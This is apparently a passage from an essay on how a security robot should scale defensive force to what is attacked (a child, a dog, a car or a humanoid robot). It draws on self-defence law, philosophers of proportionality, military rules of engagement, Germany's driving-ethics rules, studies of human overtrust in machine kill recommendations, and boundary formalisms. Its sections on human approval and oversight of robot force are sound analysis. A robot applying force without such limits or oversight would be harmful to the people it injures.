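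Property gets much less protection. The defender must normally ask the other person to stop before using any force. Deadly force is permissible only against someone who is trying to take over the defender's home, or who is committing a serious property crime, such as arson or burglary, and has used or threatened deadly force or could not be resisted with milder force without exposing the defender or someone else present to a substantial danger of serious injury. A separate rule forbids owners to protect property with devices that they have designed to cause death or serious injury, or that they know carry a substantial risk of either. Hawaii's statute is based on the Code, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* likewise says that protective devices that may injure people are strictly limited.

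In the car park, which section of the Code applies depends on what the man attacks. The Code's definition of "deadly force" includes force that the person using it knows creates a substantial risk of serious injury, so throwing the man onto concrete would probably count. Whoever deployed the robot could justify that to defend the child if nothing milder would work, but not to defend the car, the dog or the humanoid robot, because the law treats all three as property.

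The special rule for homes shows that the line between people and things is not always clear. *Use of Force in Protecting Property* (Getzler, 2006) finds that violence in defence of property is hard to justify under the common law when no person is under threat, yet the law sometimes treats property as though it were part of its owner. That may explain why people feel a break-in at home as an attack on themselves. The idea does not extend easily to a car park full of strangers' cars.

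Police rules make a similar distinction. Under principle 9 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), officers may fire at people only in a few circumstances, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may intentionally kill with a firearm only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". A UN investigator quoted by the UN's crime office, UNODC, summarized this by saying that a life may be taken intentionally "only to save another life".

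Other principles require officers to try non-violent means first, act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and normally give a warning before firing. Like necessity, the rules on warnings and non-violent means require little knowledge of the victim, but a robot could not follow principle 9 without knowing whether a person was in danger. The document does not say whether "life" includes a dog's, but its references to human rights and preserving human life strongly suggest that it does not.

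### Killing for a dog

The law ranks a dog no higher than a car, which many people would find hard to accept. Marceau (2015) tests the rule in *Killing For Your Dog* with the case of James, a lonely widower whose closest companion is his ageing dog. A group of teenagers stops them in a park. One boy demands the dog and, when James refuses, moves a large knife towards its throat. James cannot get away, so he pulls out his old army knife and thrusts it at the boy.

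If James kills the boy, he is probably guilty of homicide in most or all American states, with no complete defence. If the boy kills James instead, the boy may go free. Legally, the boy was threatening only property, so James's deadly force was unlawful, and in some states the boy may respond with deadly force. Had the boy threatened James's son, James would have had a full defence. A robot that knocked the man down to save the dog could likewise give him a right to use force in response, because the robot's force would then be unlawful.

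Marceau reviewed the available defences and found that none fits the use of deadly force to protect an animal. Defence of property excludes deadly force, and defence of others covers only human beings. Some states allow deadly force to prevent certain felonies, and most states make some animal abuse a felony, but almost all the qualifying felonies threaten people. Texas may be an exception because it sometimes allows deadly force against theft or criminal damage at night, but that rule protects a dog only as property.

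Letting James use any force short of deadly force may not be enough, because so much force counts as deadly. Marceau lists 43 states, along with the District of Columbia, that include force causing serious bodily injury, even if nobody dies. Courts have treated a stab in the shoulder, a blow with a baseball bat that broke an arm, and a bottle to the mouth as deadly force, and one court left a jury to decide whether a headlock qualified. A risk can also be "substantial" when the injury is well below 50 per cent likely. Anyone who does more than push or perhaps punch a dog's attacker is therefore taking a legal risk, and a push may only provoke a man with a knife.

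A robot might do better than James here, because a strong machine could hold a man's wrist without breaking it. The more gently the robot can restrain someone, the less the law's low limit on force in defense of a dog matters in practice.

Colorado avoids part of the problem by defining force as deadly only if the user intends to kill and does kill. The Colorado Revised Statutes allow "reasonable and appropriate" force to protect property but reserve deadly force for defending people. Marceau thinks this goes too far, because someone who unintentionally killed a person over an ordinary possession could claim the defence. He considers a scale that would allow intentional killing only to protect human life, serious force to protect pets and minimal force to protect other property, but he finds this attractive idea hard to put into practice.

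Instead, he proposes a statute just for pets. If an attacker is about to kill or seriously injure a pet, the owner must retreat with it if they safely can. Otherwise the owner may threaten deadly force, and the attacker must then back off. An attacker who has not backed off has no right of self-defence against the threat. If the attacker stays, or threatens the owner with even a slight injury, the owner may use force that is likely to kill but must not intend to kill. The owner may skip the threat only when the danger is too immediate for a threat to save the animal.

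This would help James but not settle what a security robot should do. Marceau leaves open whether the defence should cover protecting somebody else's pet, which is what the robot would be doing. His definition of a pet also requires a close emotional bond with a human owner and excludes animals kept for their usefulness. The defence would therefore not cover protecting a stray, even though a blow hurts it just as much. The statute matches force to what the dog means to somebody rather than to the dog's own moral status.

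Legal categories have been far worse than this. Bohlen and Burns discuss an 1832 Kentucky case in which the slaveholder sued after a spring gun shot an enslaved person who was entering a warehouse to steal. A protector that relied on the law of that time and place to identify property would have classed a human being as property. The case for matching force to what is under attack is therefore stronger than the case for using current law to decide how to match it.

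Marceau also cites the legal writer Beth Ann Madeline for the view that the law should focus more on the violence of the crime than on whether the victim is human. No other view in the legal sources comes closer to status-blind design. It has some merit, since a man who will cut a dog's throat may well be dangerous to people. Marceau cites a finding that in 71 per cent of violent relationships in homes with a pet, the abuser also attacks the animal.

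The chance that the man will later hurt a person is a good reason for a robot to intervene early and stay alert, and it may also be a good reason to punish cruelty severely. It is a weaker reason to use more force in defence, because defensive force has to be justified by the harm it prevents now, and an attack that might happen next month is not imminent. The violence of the act also cannot justify more force by itself, because a man can swing a bar just as violently at a windscreen.

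### What the attacker is liable to

The courts mostly asserted that life outranks property, while philosophers have tried to explain how the value of what is under attack limits what may be done to the attacker. Jeff McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* distinguishes "narrow" proportionality, which concerns harm to people who have made themselves liable to some harm, from "wide" proportionality, which concerns harm to people who have not. Using a flamethrower to kill a man who is about to slap someone is disproportionate in the narrow sense, because he is liable to some harm but not to death.

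In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan holds that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than do somewhat less harm to an innocent bystander. He also argues that necessity, effectiveness and proportionality are "internal" to liability, meaning that nobody can be liable to a harm that is unnecessary, ineffective or disproportionate.

McMahan was not writing about machines, but his argument applies directly to the robot. When the man swings at the car, he may become liable to a firm grip on his arm, but he keeps his full right not to have his skull fractured. If the robot fractures it, the robot's makers have wronged him, not merely done more harm than good. If he had swung at the child, the same injury might not have wronged him. His liability depends partly on what he is trying to hit, so nobody can determine it from his movements alone.

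Philosophers disagree about whether necessity is a condition of liability. Helen Frowe compares McMahan's kind of account with a "proportionate means" account, on which defensive force need not be the least harmful way to avert a threat, as long as it is a means of averting it. Suppose the robot breaks the man's arm to save the child when it could simply have held him. On McMahan's account, he was not liable to the broken arm. On the proportionate means account, he may have been, though the robot might still have acted wrongly for some other reason. The dispute makes no difference in the car case, because a fractured skull is disproportionate on either account.

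The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts justifications based on an attacker's liability with lesser-evil justifications, which can permit harming someone who is not liable in order to prevent something much worse. For example, a robot might push an innocent passer-by hard enough to bruise her if that is the only way to reach the child in time, but it should not do so to reach the car. The importance of what is under attack matters even more in these cases, because the person harmed has done nothing to lose their protection from harm.

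Steinhoff raises a serious objection to strict limits of this kind in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*. He argues that appealing to the supreme value of life to rule out lethal defence against theft or minor assault has implausible implications, and that a thief does not necessarily have a right not to be killed in defence against the theft. The Model Penal Code gives him some support, since it allows a person to kill to prevent rape or kidnapping even if the victim would survive. So the case for strict limits cannot rest simply on life outranking everything else.

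If Steinhoff is right, it might be permissible to use more force to defend property than the courts say, and a robot that ignored the difference between a child and a car would make less serious mistakes. But rejecting an absolute ban on killing thieves does not show that a robot may kill to prevent a dented door. The designer still needs some idea of how much harm the attack would do.

### Can small harms add up to a life?

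A robot that adds up harms may reach a total that seems to justify killing. Suppose a man is about to wreck 10,000 parked cars and only lethal force can stop him. If each wrecked car counts as one five-thousandth of a death, the cars add up to two deaths, and a simple sum favours killing him. The sum favours killing him only if he would wreck more than 5,000 cars.

Under both the Model Penal Code and the UN principles, no amount of property is enough on its own to justify deadly force. One argument for this rule is that losses spread over 10,000 owners stay small for each of them, while the man killed to prevent them loses everything. No single owner could reasonably ask for his death to save a car, and it is not obvious why all the owners together could. Owners can also recover most of their losses through insurance or a lawsuit, but nothing can compensate the man for his death.

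On the other hand, the man is responsible for the whole loss and could prevent his own death by stopping. I think that makes him liable to considerably more force than a man who dents one door, perhaps including a real risk of injury. But his responsibility does not show that losing many replaceable things is ever as bad as losing a life.

McMahan (2011) argues in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War* that the number of people a defensive act harms can also affect whether it is proportionate, even when all of them are liable to some harm. Breaking fifty vandals' wrists to save one car might therefore be excessive even if bruising one vandal would not be.

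Some harms that look like property damage are harms to people. Marceau gives the example of a blind hiker alone in the wilderness, who may die if somebody kills her guide dog. His statute also mentions an oxygen machine, which somebody may need to breathe. An attack on a hospital's computer network can also harm people. A protector that sorted victims into people and things would underrate these attacks, so it needs to know what is under attack and who depends on it.

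A categorical rule against killing for property also leaves open how much risk of death is acceptable. Suppose that a company's robots restrain a million vandals and that each restraint carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. The robots will kill about ten people in defence of property, although no single intervention involved what most people would call deadly force. Societies routinely accept risks like this, and Bohlen and Burns defended barbed wire on similar grounds. But the company can foresee the ten deaths, unlike a human guard facing one vandal. It therefore has good reason to set a lower limit on force in defence of property than a single guard would, and perhaps to have its robots photograph most vandals instead of grabbing them.

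### A machine that can tell the difference

The devices in the old court cases could not warn anyone, recognise a firefighter or use less than full force. A modern security robot can do all of this to some extent, so its designers might reply that those cases no longer apply. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) uses Katko's case to ask whether an owner may use such robots to injure or kill thieves. The robots in a promotional video he describes behave nothing like a shotgun wired to a door. They roll up while a hooded man is peering through the windows of a building, and he runs away.

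The reply answers part of the courts' reasoning. The Supreme Court of California worried that a device could not recognise, as a person might, that deadly force was unnecessary, but a robot with good cameras might be able to detect this. This ability could also affect who is held responsible for mistakes. The law protects a human guard who reasonably but wrongly takes a visitor for a dangerous burglar, but in *State v. Green* (1921) a South Carolina court refused to extend this protection to a man who had set a spring gun.

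Bohlen and Burns defended the refusal on the grounds that a human guard must believe there is danger, and that someone on the spot might always see through misleading appearances. On this reasoning, a robot qualifies for the more lenient rule only if it can detect when appearances are misleading. A machine that only sorts what it sees into a few fixed categories is still rather like a spring gun in this respect.

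The rest of the courts' reasoning applies however capable the device is. A robot with perfect perception in Ceballos's garage would have detected a 16-year-old with a crowbar and an empty house, and the law would still have forbidden it to shoot him in the face. That information would only have made it clearer that shooting him was wrong.

One reason to allow a robot less force than a human guard is that a damaged robot can be repaired. Part of the justification for deadly force against a burglar is that gentler methods might get the guard stabbed. Unless the robot is a moral patient or another person is nearby, that part of the justification disappears, and the robot should accept damage to itself rather than seriously injure a thief.

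A defender of status-blind design can point out that the courts mostly wanted devices to distinguish between intruders. A robot could notice that the man with the bar is drunk, or a teenager, or about to give up, and still ignore whether he is attacking a child or a car. This is a fair point about the cases of the policeman at the shop door and the child caught on barbed wire. But Ceballos also lost because nobody was at home, which is a fact about what was under attack.

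A robot that ignores the moral status of what it defends must use the same limit on force whether someone attacks a child or a car. Unless it can stop the attacker without seriously hurting him, that limit will be too low for the child or too high for the car.

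## Two compromises: capping force by status, or letting people decide

A designer can accept that force should match what is under attack and still want the robot to help every victim. The robot could respond to any attack and use what it knows about the victim only to limit how badly it may hurt the attacker. The designer could instead have people decide, in advance or on the spot, whom the robot may defend and how.

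### A blind trigger with a ceiling

The capped design amounts to a procedure with five steps:

1. Detect an attack, whatever the target is.
2. Warn the attacker by shouting, flashing lights or announcing that the police are coming.
3. Block the attack by standing in the way or putting up a shield.
4. Restrain the attacker, for example by gripping his wrist, without injuring him.
5. Injure him, but only with positive evidence that a person is in danger, and only if nothing milder would stop him.

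After each step, the robot checks whether the attack has ended and stops if it has. It can skip a step that would take too long. A warning lasts two seconds and the bar may land in half a second, so a robot that always warned first would often act too late. No matter how little time it has, the robot may not injure anyone without the evidence step five requires.

That evidence has to show danger to a person, but the person need not be the man's target. If somebody is asleep on the back seat of the car, or depends on the oxygen machine the man is about to smash, the robot may use as much force as it would to protect the child. If the robot cannot tell whether a person is in danger, the limit on force stays low, so any harm from its ignorance falls on the victim rather than the attacker.

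Suppose the man swings at the car. The robot shouts, rolls between him and the windscreen and takes the next blow on its own casing. When he walks round it, it grips his wrist. If he tears himself loose and only a throw onto the concrete would stop him, it lets him carry on, films him and waits for the police. The dog and the humanoid robot get the same help, and the dog may die once the man breaks free. For the child, the robot goes straight to whatever will work in time, even if that means throwing the man onto the concrete.

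Treating a dog like a car at the last step is hard to defend if the dog's pain matters as much as Singer thinks. A designer could add a middle tier that allowed riskier holds to defend animals, much like the scale Marceau considered. The robot would then have to tell a dog from a bag of rubbish before using such a hold.

Soldiers at checkpoints already work in a similar way. According to the US Army handbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020), they can slow an approaching vehicle with signs, loudspeakers, barricades, tyre strips, laser dazzlers and warning shots. The driver's response also helps them judge what he intends, since a driver who was just inattentive would probably brake at the first sign rather than swerve round the barricade and speed up. Similarly, every second the security robot spends blocking the man would give it another second to work out whether the shape beside the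 wheel is a coat or a child.

Restraint is the most worrying of the supposedly harmless steps, because a grip that only annoys a young man can break an old man's wrist. A cautious company might therefore limit the grip to what a frail person could bear, or defend cars with only the warning and the barrier. With the second option, the robot would need to know something about the victim one step earlier, before it restrains anyone.

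### Safety devices that stop for anything

Factories have used blind triggers for decades. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across the opening of a machine such as a metal press, and the press stops when anything breaks a beam, whether it is a hand, a sleeve or a broom. Engineers place the curtain far enough away that the press stops before a hand can reach it. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the press takes a tenth of a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 20 centimetres from the danger, plus an allowance for how far fingers can reach through before the curtain detects them.

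Some table saws carry a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity far better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, which releases a spring that drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops in about five milliseconds. Salespeople demonstrate this with a hot dog, which sets off the brake just as a finger would. Wet timber can also set it off, and the owner then has to buy a new brake and often a new blade.

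These devices can be indiscriminate because a false alarm causes little disruption and hurts nobody. The same reasoning supports a robot shouting at the man and standing in his way, whatever he is attacking. It no longer applies once the robot uses physical force on him, because the robot is then stopping a person, who can be hurt. A spring gun was as indiscriminate as a light curtain, but it shot whoever set it off.

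Even in factories, engineers give up some blindness when stopping becomes expensive. Where pallets have to pass through a light curtain all day, they add sensors that recognise a pallet and briefly switch the curtain off. Anyone who slips in beside the pallet then has no protection. The owners of a security robot that blocked every mechanic carrying a hammer would likewise soon want it to recognise mechanics.

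### How the ceiling can fail

Step five still requires the robot to classify the victim, but only when the milder steps have failed. If those steps end 95 of every 100 attacks, a wrong classification can do harm only in the other five. If the robot had to classify the victim before doing anything, any such mistake could leave a victim without help.

The remaining mistakes are serious. The guard might find no positive evidence that a child under a blanket is a person. It might also be misled by a humanoid robot's face, voice and perhaps scream, and fracture a man's skull to save a machine that feels nothing. Manufacturers could make humanoid robots broadcast a signal that identifies them as machines. But somebody could clip the same transmitter to a child's coat, so the guard should never let the signal outweigh other signs that a person is there.

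An attacker who knows the limit on force can plan around it. A vandal who expects the robot only to grab his wrist can bring two friends, and a robot with two arms cannot hold all three. Someone who wants a rival hurt could play a recording of a screaming child while the rival hammers on his own old car, to try to make the robot use more force against him.

Keeping the ceiling secret would not work for long, because people would see what the robots did. It would also be unfair to people who could not know what force they were risking. Legal limits on force are public, so anybody can find out that a shopkeeper may not shoot a shoplifter. Shops rely on cameras, insurance and the police instead, but none of these would bring back the dog.

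A company might let its robots exceed the ceiling at random, so that vandals could never count on facing only limited force. An unlucky vandal would then suffer a fractured skull for damaging a windscreen, although he was no more liable to that harm than other vandals.

The ceiling also doesn't settle whom the robot should rescue first. Suppose one man attacks the child and another attacks the dog at opposite ends of the car park. A robot that went to the first attack it noticed might protect the dog and reach the child too late. To avoid this, somebody has to write a ranking of victims for the robot to follow.

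### Lists of what to defend

If people write the ranking, the robot doesn't need to form a view about who matters. Its behaviour is still status-sensitive, because it treats victims differently. But it applies a judgement that other people made and can be asked to justify, an arrangement armies have long experience of.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when military forces may fight and within what limits. The standing rules for US forces, which *Rules of Engagement* reprints in part, define a hostile act as an attack on the United States, its forces or "other designated persons or property". Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may extend protection to designated foreign nationals and their property, so soldiers abroad do not decide for themselves that a foreign village matters enough to defend. Soldiers may carry a pocket card listing the people and property they are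 allowed to protect with force, up to and including deadly force.

Designation can differ a great deal from moral status. *Rules of Engagement Dilemma Training*, a set of US Army practice cases for peace operations, lists arson or looting at a civilian facility separately from the same crimes at a facility under the task force's protection. The fires may be identical and the people inside may matter equally, but someone has designated one building for protection, perhaps because the mission depends on it.

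These rules depend heavily on the list. Force used in self-defence may be more intense than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires. That limit is close to what philosophers call necessity, and it does not depend on how much the victim is worth. The rules do grade property, however, and in most operations other than war, soldiers may not use deadly force to protect property that is not essential to the mission.

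The handbook chapter suggests a training exercise in which a soldier guards ration packs and an actor tries to steal them. The soldier may use less than deadly force to stop the thief. If the thief threatens the soldier's life, the soldier may use deadly force, but only to save himself, not the rations. A robot guarding the rations would usually have no life of its own to defend, so a threat to smash it would not entitle it to use more force.

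The same rules contain something close to a blind trigger. US warships must act against piracy in international waters whether the victim's ship is American or foreign, and the crew's right of self-defence then extends to the people and vessels they are helping. A security robot could similarly treat anyone it had begun to help as listed until the danger was over, so it would not need an advance list of residents or customers.

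### Germany's rules for automated driving

Germany made a more detailed attempt to fix such priorities in advance. In 2016 the transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop, led by a former constitutional judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. These were non-binding recommendations, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) explained. In 2021 the German parliament passed a law on autonomous driving that gives priority to human life and bans weighing people by personal features.

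Under rule 7, a car that cannot avoid doing harm must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Like Asimov's First Law, the rules put humans ahead of other entities but treat all humans alike. The First Law doesn't mention animals, but the commission thought that when no person is at risk, protecting "highly developed" animals should come before preventing simple, calculable damage to property.

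The commission was writing about cars that might hit somebody, and a guard that hurts an attacker is a different case. But the commission's ranking would settle the order of rescue in the car park. The robot would go to the child first, then the dog, then the car. If two children were in danger, it could not prefer the younger.

It is less clear whether the robot should save two people before one. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but it refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. When several lives are already in danger, it seemed reasonable to the commission to choose the course that would lose the fewest lives, but its members could not agree on every aspect and asked for more research. A robot choosing between two rescues is in roughly that position, so the commission's guidance would not give the robot's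 programmers complete instructions.

The commission also doubted its own ranking. Damaging property could cause an oil spill from a road tanker or bring down a city's power grid, and either might hurt far more people than the original accident. It adopted the ranking anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce accidents in most cases, while a system that traced every consequence was not yet feasible. That was a sensible reason to use a crude rule in 2017, but it also means the rule should change as machines get better at foreseeing who depends on a piece of property.

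### Whose decision is it?

The proposal to let people decide leaves open which people should decide. The owner of the car park, the guard the robot replaces, the manufacturer and the regulator could all claim the right to decide. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. If a machine bears no moral responsibility, it acts on behalf of some human, and we must determine which one. Thoma distinguishes low-level agents, such as users or the workers a machine replaces, from high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many machines at once.

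The answer affects what the machine should do, even when everyone has the same values. In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

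Suppose a designer sets a policy for 100 independent cases of this kind. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. To the designer, the cautious policy looks very hard to justify. The coordinator and the designer can both be reasonable and still give the machine opposite instructions.

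The same conflict could arise in the car park. An operator watching one robot through a camera might prefer a hold that is certain to protect one of several victims to a throw that may protect all of them or none. A company with 10,000 robots would see the throw as part of a policy and might require it. So a rule written in advance and a decision made on the spot can lead to different responses to the same attack, even though both put humans in charge.

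Thoma also discusses letting users adjust a machine's ethical settings, which some writers support because they think imposing one setting on everybody would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that it is paternalistic only if the choice was the user's to make. A dog's owner may decide how much to spend on the dog, but how badly to hurt a stranger to protect it isn't the owner's decision alone, because the stranger also has a claim. An owner could reasonably set the robot's maximum force below the legal limit, but should not be able to set it higher.

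A related problem is who to blame. Thoma thinks it is unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from a designer's position, and equally unfair to hold designers responsible for the total effect of choices that make sense only from a user's. If the company writes the policy that makes its robots throw people, it should answer for the injuries, even if an operator pressed the button.

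### Asking a human to approve force

The usual way to put a person in charge is to require the machine to get permission before it hurts anybody. The robot could shout, block and hold without permission, then send pictures to an operator who decides whether it may throw the man. This works only if the operator really checks what the robot reports.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people treat such reports in two simulations of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The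 robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72 per cent for initial answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference, and human-like behaviour made only a small one.

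The participants were students and people recruited online, not trained operators, and the task left them unsure of what they had seen. Relying on a second opinion would have been sensible if that opinion had been reliable. They also never learned whether the robot was right, whereas a security operator could find out by reviewing months of footage. People who first thought they saw civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who first thought they saw enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill. The results show that human approval can add very little, though not that every operator will defer this often.

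Asking an operator helps much less if the operator tends to defer to the robot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the robot wrongly reports a person in danger in 10 per cent of cases, and an operator who saw only the pictures would make the same mistake 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and both must agree before the robot injures anyone, they wrongly agree in 3 per cent of cases. If the operator sees the robot's report and defers to it in 60 per cent of the cases where the operator would otherwise have been right, they wrongly agree in 7.2 per cent, and more than half of the benefit of asking is lost.

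A better system would hide the robot's opinion from operators and treat their first answer as final. Asking them to answer before they see the robot's opinion would not be enough, because Holbrook's participants did that and then changed their answers. But independent checks also block some justified rescues. If the operator fails to recognise 30 per cent of the children who are in danger, those children will not get the force that could save them, even when the robot is right.

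Public opinion favours human control over killing, though less firmly than one might expect. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but average support for it fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

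In *Algorithmic Aversion*, a survey experiment with 999 Americans, participants chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a military operation authorised by the United Nations. Many disliked the autonomous drone, but support shifted towards it quickly when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling them that military commanders would take responsibility did not detectably increase support for it. Much of the public's preference for human control therefore seems to rest on a belief that humans make fewer mistakes, and people have little reason to believe this of an operator who merely repeats the machine's output. Neither survey covered car parks, or dogs or robots as victims.

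AI developers have their own reasons to make their systems ask first. In its January 2026 constitution for general-access Claude models, Anthropic tells them to prefer cautious options, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic unilateral action. It gives them a special responsibility not to cause harm themselves, which it distinguishes from intervening unasked to prevent harm by others, and it wants many limits on such intervention. Anthropic also points out that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a good reason for caution in a fleet of identical guards. Anthropic was not writing about security robots, but a model that followed this guidance in one would presumably call for help, and would throw somebody only if its operators had authorised it to.

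### Delay and victims nobody listed

An operator needs several seconds to look at the pictures, understand them and answer. That is fast enough when a burglar is working on a lock, but far too slow when a bar will land in half a second. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving faced a similar problem with cars that hand control back to a driver. It said that if there is no time for a handover, the car should keep control and bring itself into a safe condition, which usually means stopping. A guard has no equivalent safe condition, because if it stops and waits, the man hits the child.

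The only way round this is to authorise injurious force in advance for some cases, most obviously when there is positive evidence that a person is in danger. The robot must then judge for itself whether that evidence exists, so in fast attacks a design that requires human approval works the same way as the capped design. Human approval remains useful in slower conflicts and for setting the ceiling on force.

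Lists fail in a different way, because the people who write them cannot foresee every victim. Under *Rules of Engagement*, commanders can ask for extra authority, but some requests have to go up the chain of command, and any headquarters on the way can refuse. A soldier who sees somebody beating an unlisted child can at least radio a superior to plead for permission, or disobey, but a robot that defended only what was on its list would not intervene.

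The list is most likely to leave out people its writers despise or have forgotten, as Asimov's Solarians left out everybody with a foreign accent. It is therefore safer to use the list only to decide whom the robot may defend with injurious force, and to have it take harmless steps for every victim. If a man attacked a stray dog that nobody had thought to list, the robot would still warn him, shield the dog and hold his wrist, but if those steps failed, it would have to let him continue.

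## Can an agent recognise an attack without knowing what the victim is?

The capped design first instructs the agent to detect an attack, whatever the target is. In the car park, the attack seems easy to detect because we already know the man is doing something wrong. If he owned the car and were smashing it for fun before it went to the scrapyard in the morning, he would swing the same bar and break the same glass, but he would be doing nothing wrong.

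Many lawful acts look like attacks. An owner may crush a car, a vet may put down a dog, a farmer may slaughter a cow and a technician may switch off a machine, but nobody may crush or slaughter a child. A protector that knows nothing about the victim can't reliably tell the lawful acts from the crimes, so it will either stop vets and farmers from doing their jobs or fail to stop some murders. Its designers could write exceptions for cars, dogs, cows and machines, but the protector would have to recognise them to apply the exceptions, so it would no longer be blind.

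### Whose permission counts

Whether such an act is wrong depends partly on who does it and with whose permission. A stranger who crushes the car commits a crime, even though the car's moral status is the same as when its owner was going to crush it. In principle, a robot could check for permission without forming any view about moral status.

However, who can give permission, and for what, depends on what the victim is. A car's owner can agree to almost anything being done to it. A dog's owner can ask a vet to put it down but cannot let anyone torture it. A child's parents can agree to an operation on her but not to her murder, and an adult of sound mind normally decides about her own operations. Somebody therefore has to know what the victim is before anyone can tell whether the right person gave permission.

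The blind rule would also stop the vet from ending a dying dog's pain, and the dog's own interests count against that. So even a critic of meat-eating, who might say that stopping the farmer would be no mistake, has a reason to object to the rule.

### The surgeon's scalpel

Davidad raised a version of this objection to his own proposal. His example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* is a person who consents to a surgeon cutting out a cancerous tumour. Unless the theory can account for that consent, the patient and the surgeon can do nothing to stop an "overzealous boundary-protector" from blocking the operation. Knowing that the patient is human doesn't help, so a guard that defended only humans would make the same mistake.

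The remedy he has in mind is a "boundary protocol", from Critch's fuller version of the theory. Roughly, an agent would find and follow the right procedure for dealing with another agent's boundary, which would make cooperation between them safe. Davidad thinks that protocols, if they work out, would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries. But in 2024 he wrote that he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details and hoped Critch could give some indications.

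Critch had already sketched a simple case in which two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Each has a decision rule that uses its present inner state, actions and perceptions to give probabilities for its next inner state and action. Suppose Alex leaves Bailey's rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up. DNA then crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because Bailey's own rule produced the opening.

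Surgery is harder to describe in this way. A patient under general anaesthetic can't make decisions during the operation, so a protocol would have to rely on a decision she made earlier. If she is having a kidney removed, for example, it would also have to record which kidney she agreed to lose, whom she allowed to remove it and whether she has since changed her mind.

The infiltration formula cannot supply any of this, because it counts a fully predictable breach as zero, as it did for the dog that was certain to be beaten. The result would be zero for a patient who was awake and knew exactly when and how the surgeon would cut, and also for a hostage who knew the same about her captor, so the formula cannot distinguish someone who consents to being cut from someone who dreads it.

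Even the order of events is hard to formalise. The patient must consent before the operation, but the formalism uses a single clock for the whole world, which davidad calls "clearly inadequate". He would prefer to order events by which can cause which. That would make it easier to state that the patient's decision led to the operation, but a decision that somebody tricked her into making would also lead to it.

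In a forum discussion, *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one participant also offers the surgeon as a counterexample to a rule against crossing boundaries. The other replies that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but adds that consent "does not always nullify membrane violations" ("membrane" here means boundary). That participant does not explain when consent is not enough, which a designer would need to know.

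The first participant gives killing Hitler in 1940 as another example that consent cannot explain. The other wonders whether the theory should minimise the net number of violations, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism. Every guard that uses force needs some answer to this problem, since the man with the bar has not consented to a robot throwing him onto the concrete. A second blind guard that saw only the throw might try to rescue him.

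### A virus and a nutrient

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asks whether a virus violates a cell's boundary when it infects the cell. Viruses generally enter without force because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The commenter can't say how the two cases differ, "at least as long as we're not allowed to refer to preferences".

The nutrient feeds the cell and the virus ruins it, but distinguishing them that way appeals to the cell's interests, and Critch meant the definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to rest on information alone. The test from the DNA exchange doesn't separate the two cases either, because the cell's decision rule was running when it admitted the virus, just as Bailey's was.

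Davidad's prediction-error test is better at telling a nutrient from a virus. A model of a working cell predicts that the cell will keep making its own proteins. This prediction still holds when the cell takes in a nutrient, but fails when a virus redirects the cell to making more viruses. Davidad similarly says that giving someone food is probably not a violation if it falls within normal "operating conditions" and the person has the usual control over whether to accept it.

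Somebody still has to choose the model. The infection would be a breach under a model of a healthy cell, but a model fitted to actual cells, including infected ones, might predict it fairly well. A gene therapy that permanently changed a diseased cell would be a breach under a model fitted to the diseased cell and a repair under a model of a healthy one. The healthy model is the sensible choice, but the reason is that health is good for the cell.

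This is a judgement about interests or proper functioning, and it need not involve moral status. We can say that a virus is bad for a cell without thinking the cell matters morally. So the puzzle shows that a protector needs to know what kind of thing each victim is, but not that it has to rank victims by moral status. If the man in the car park pours water into the dog's bowl, he is being kind, but if he pours it into the car's fuel tank, he is wrecking the engine. A robot that gave the dog and the car equal weight would still have to tell them apart to recognise the attack.

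### Judging by conduct

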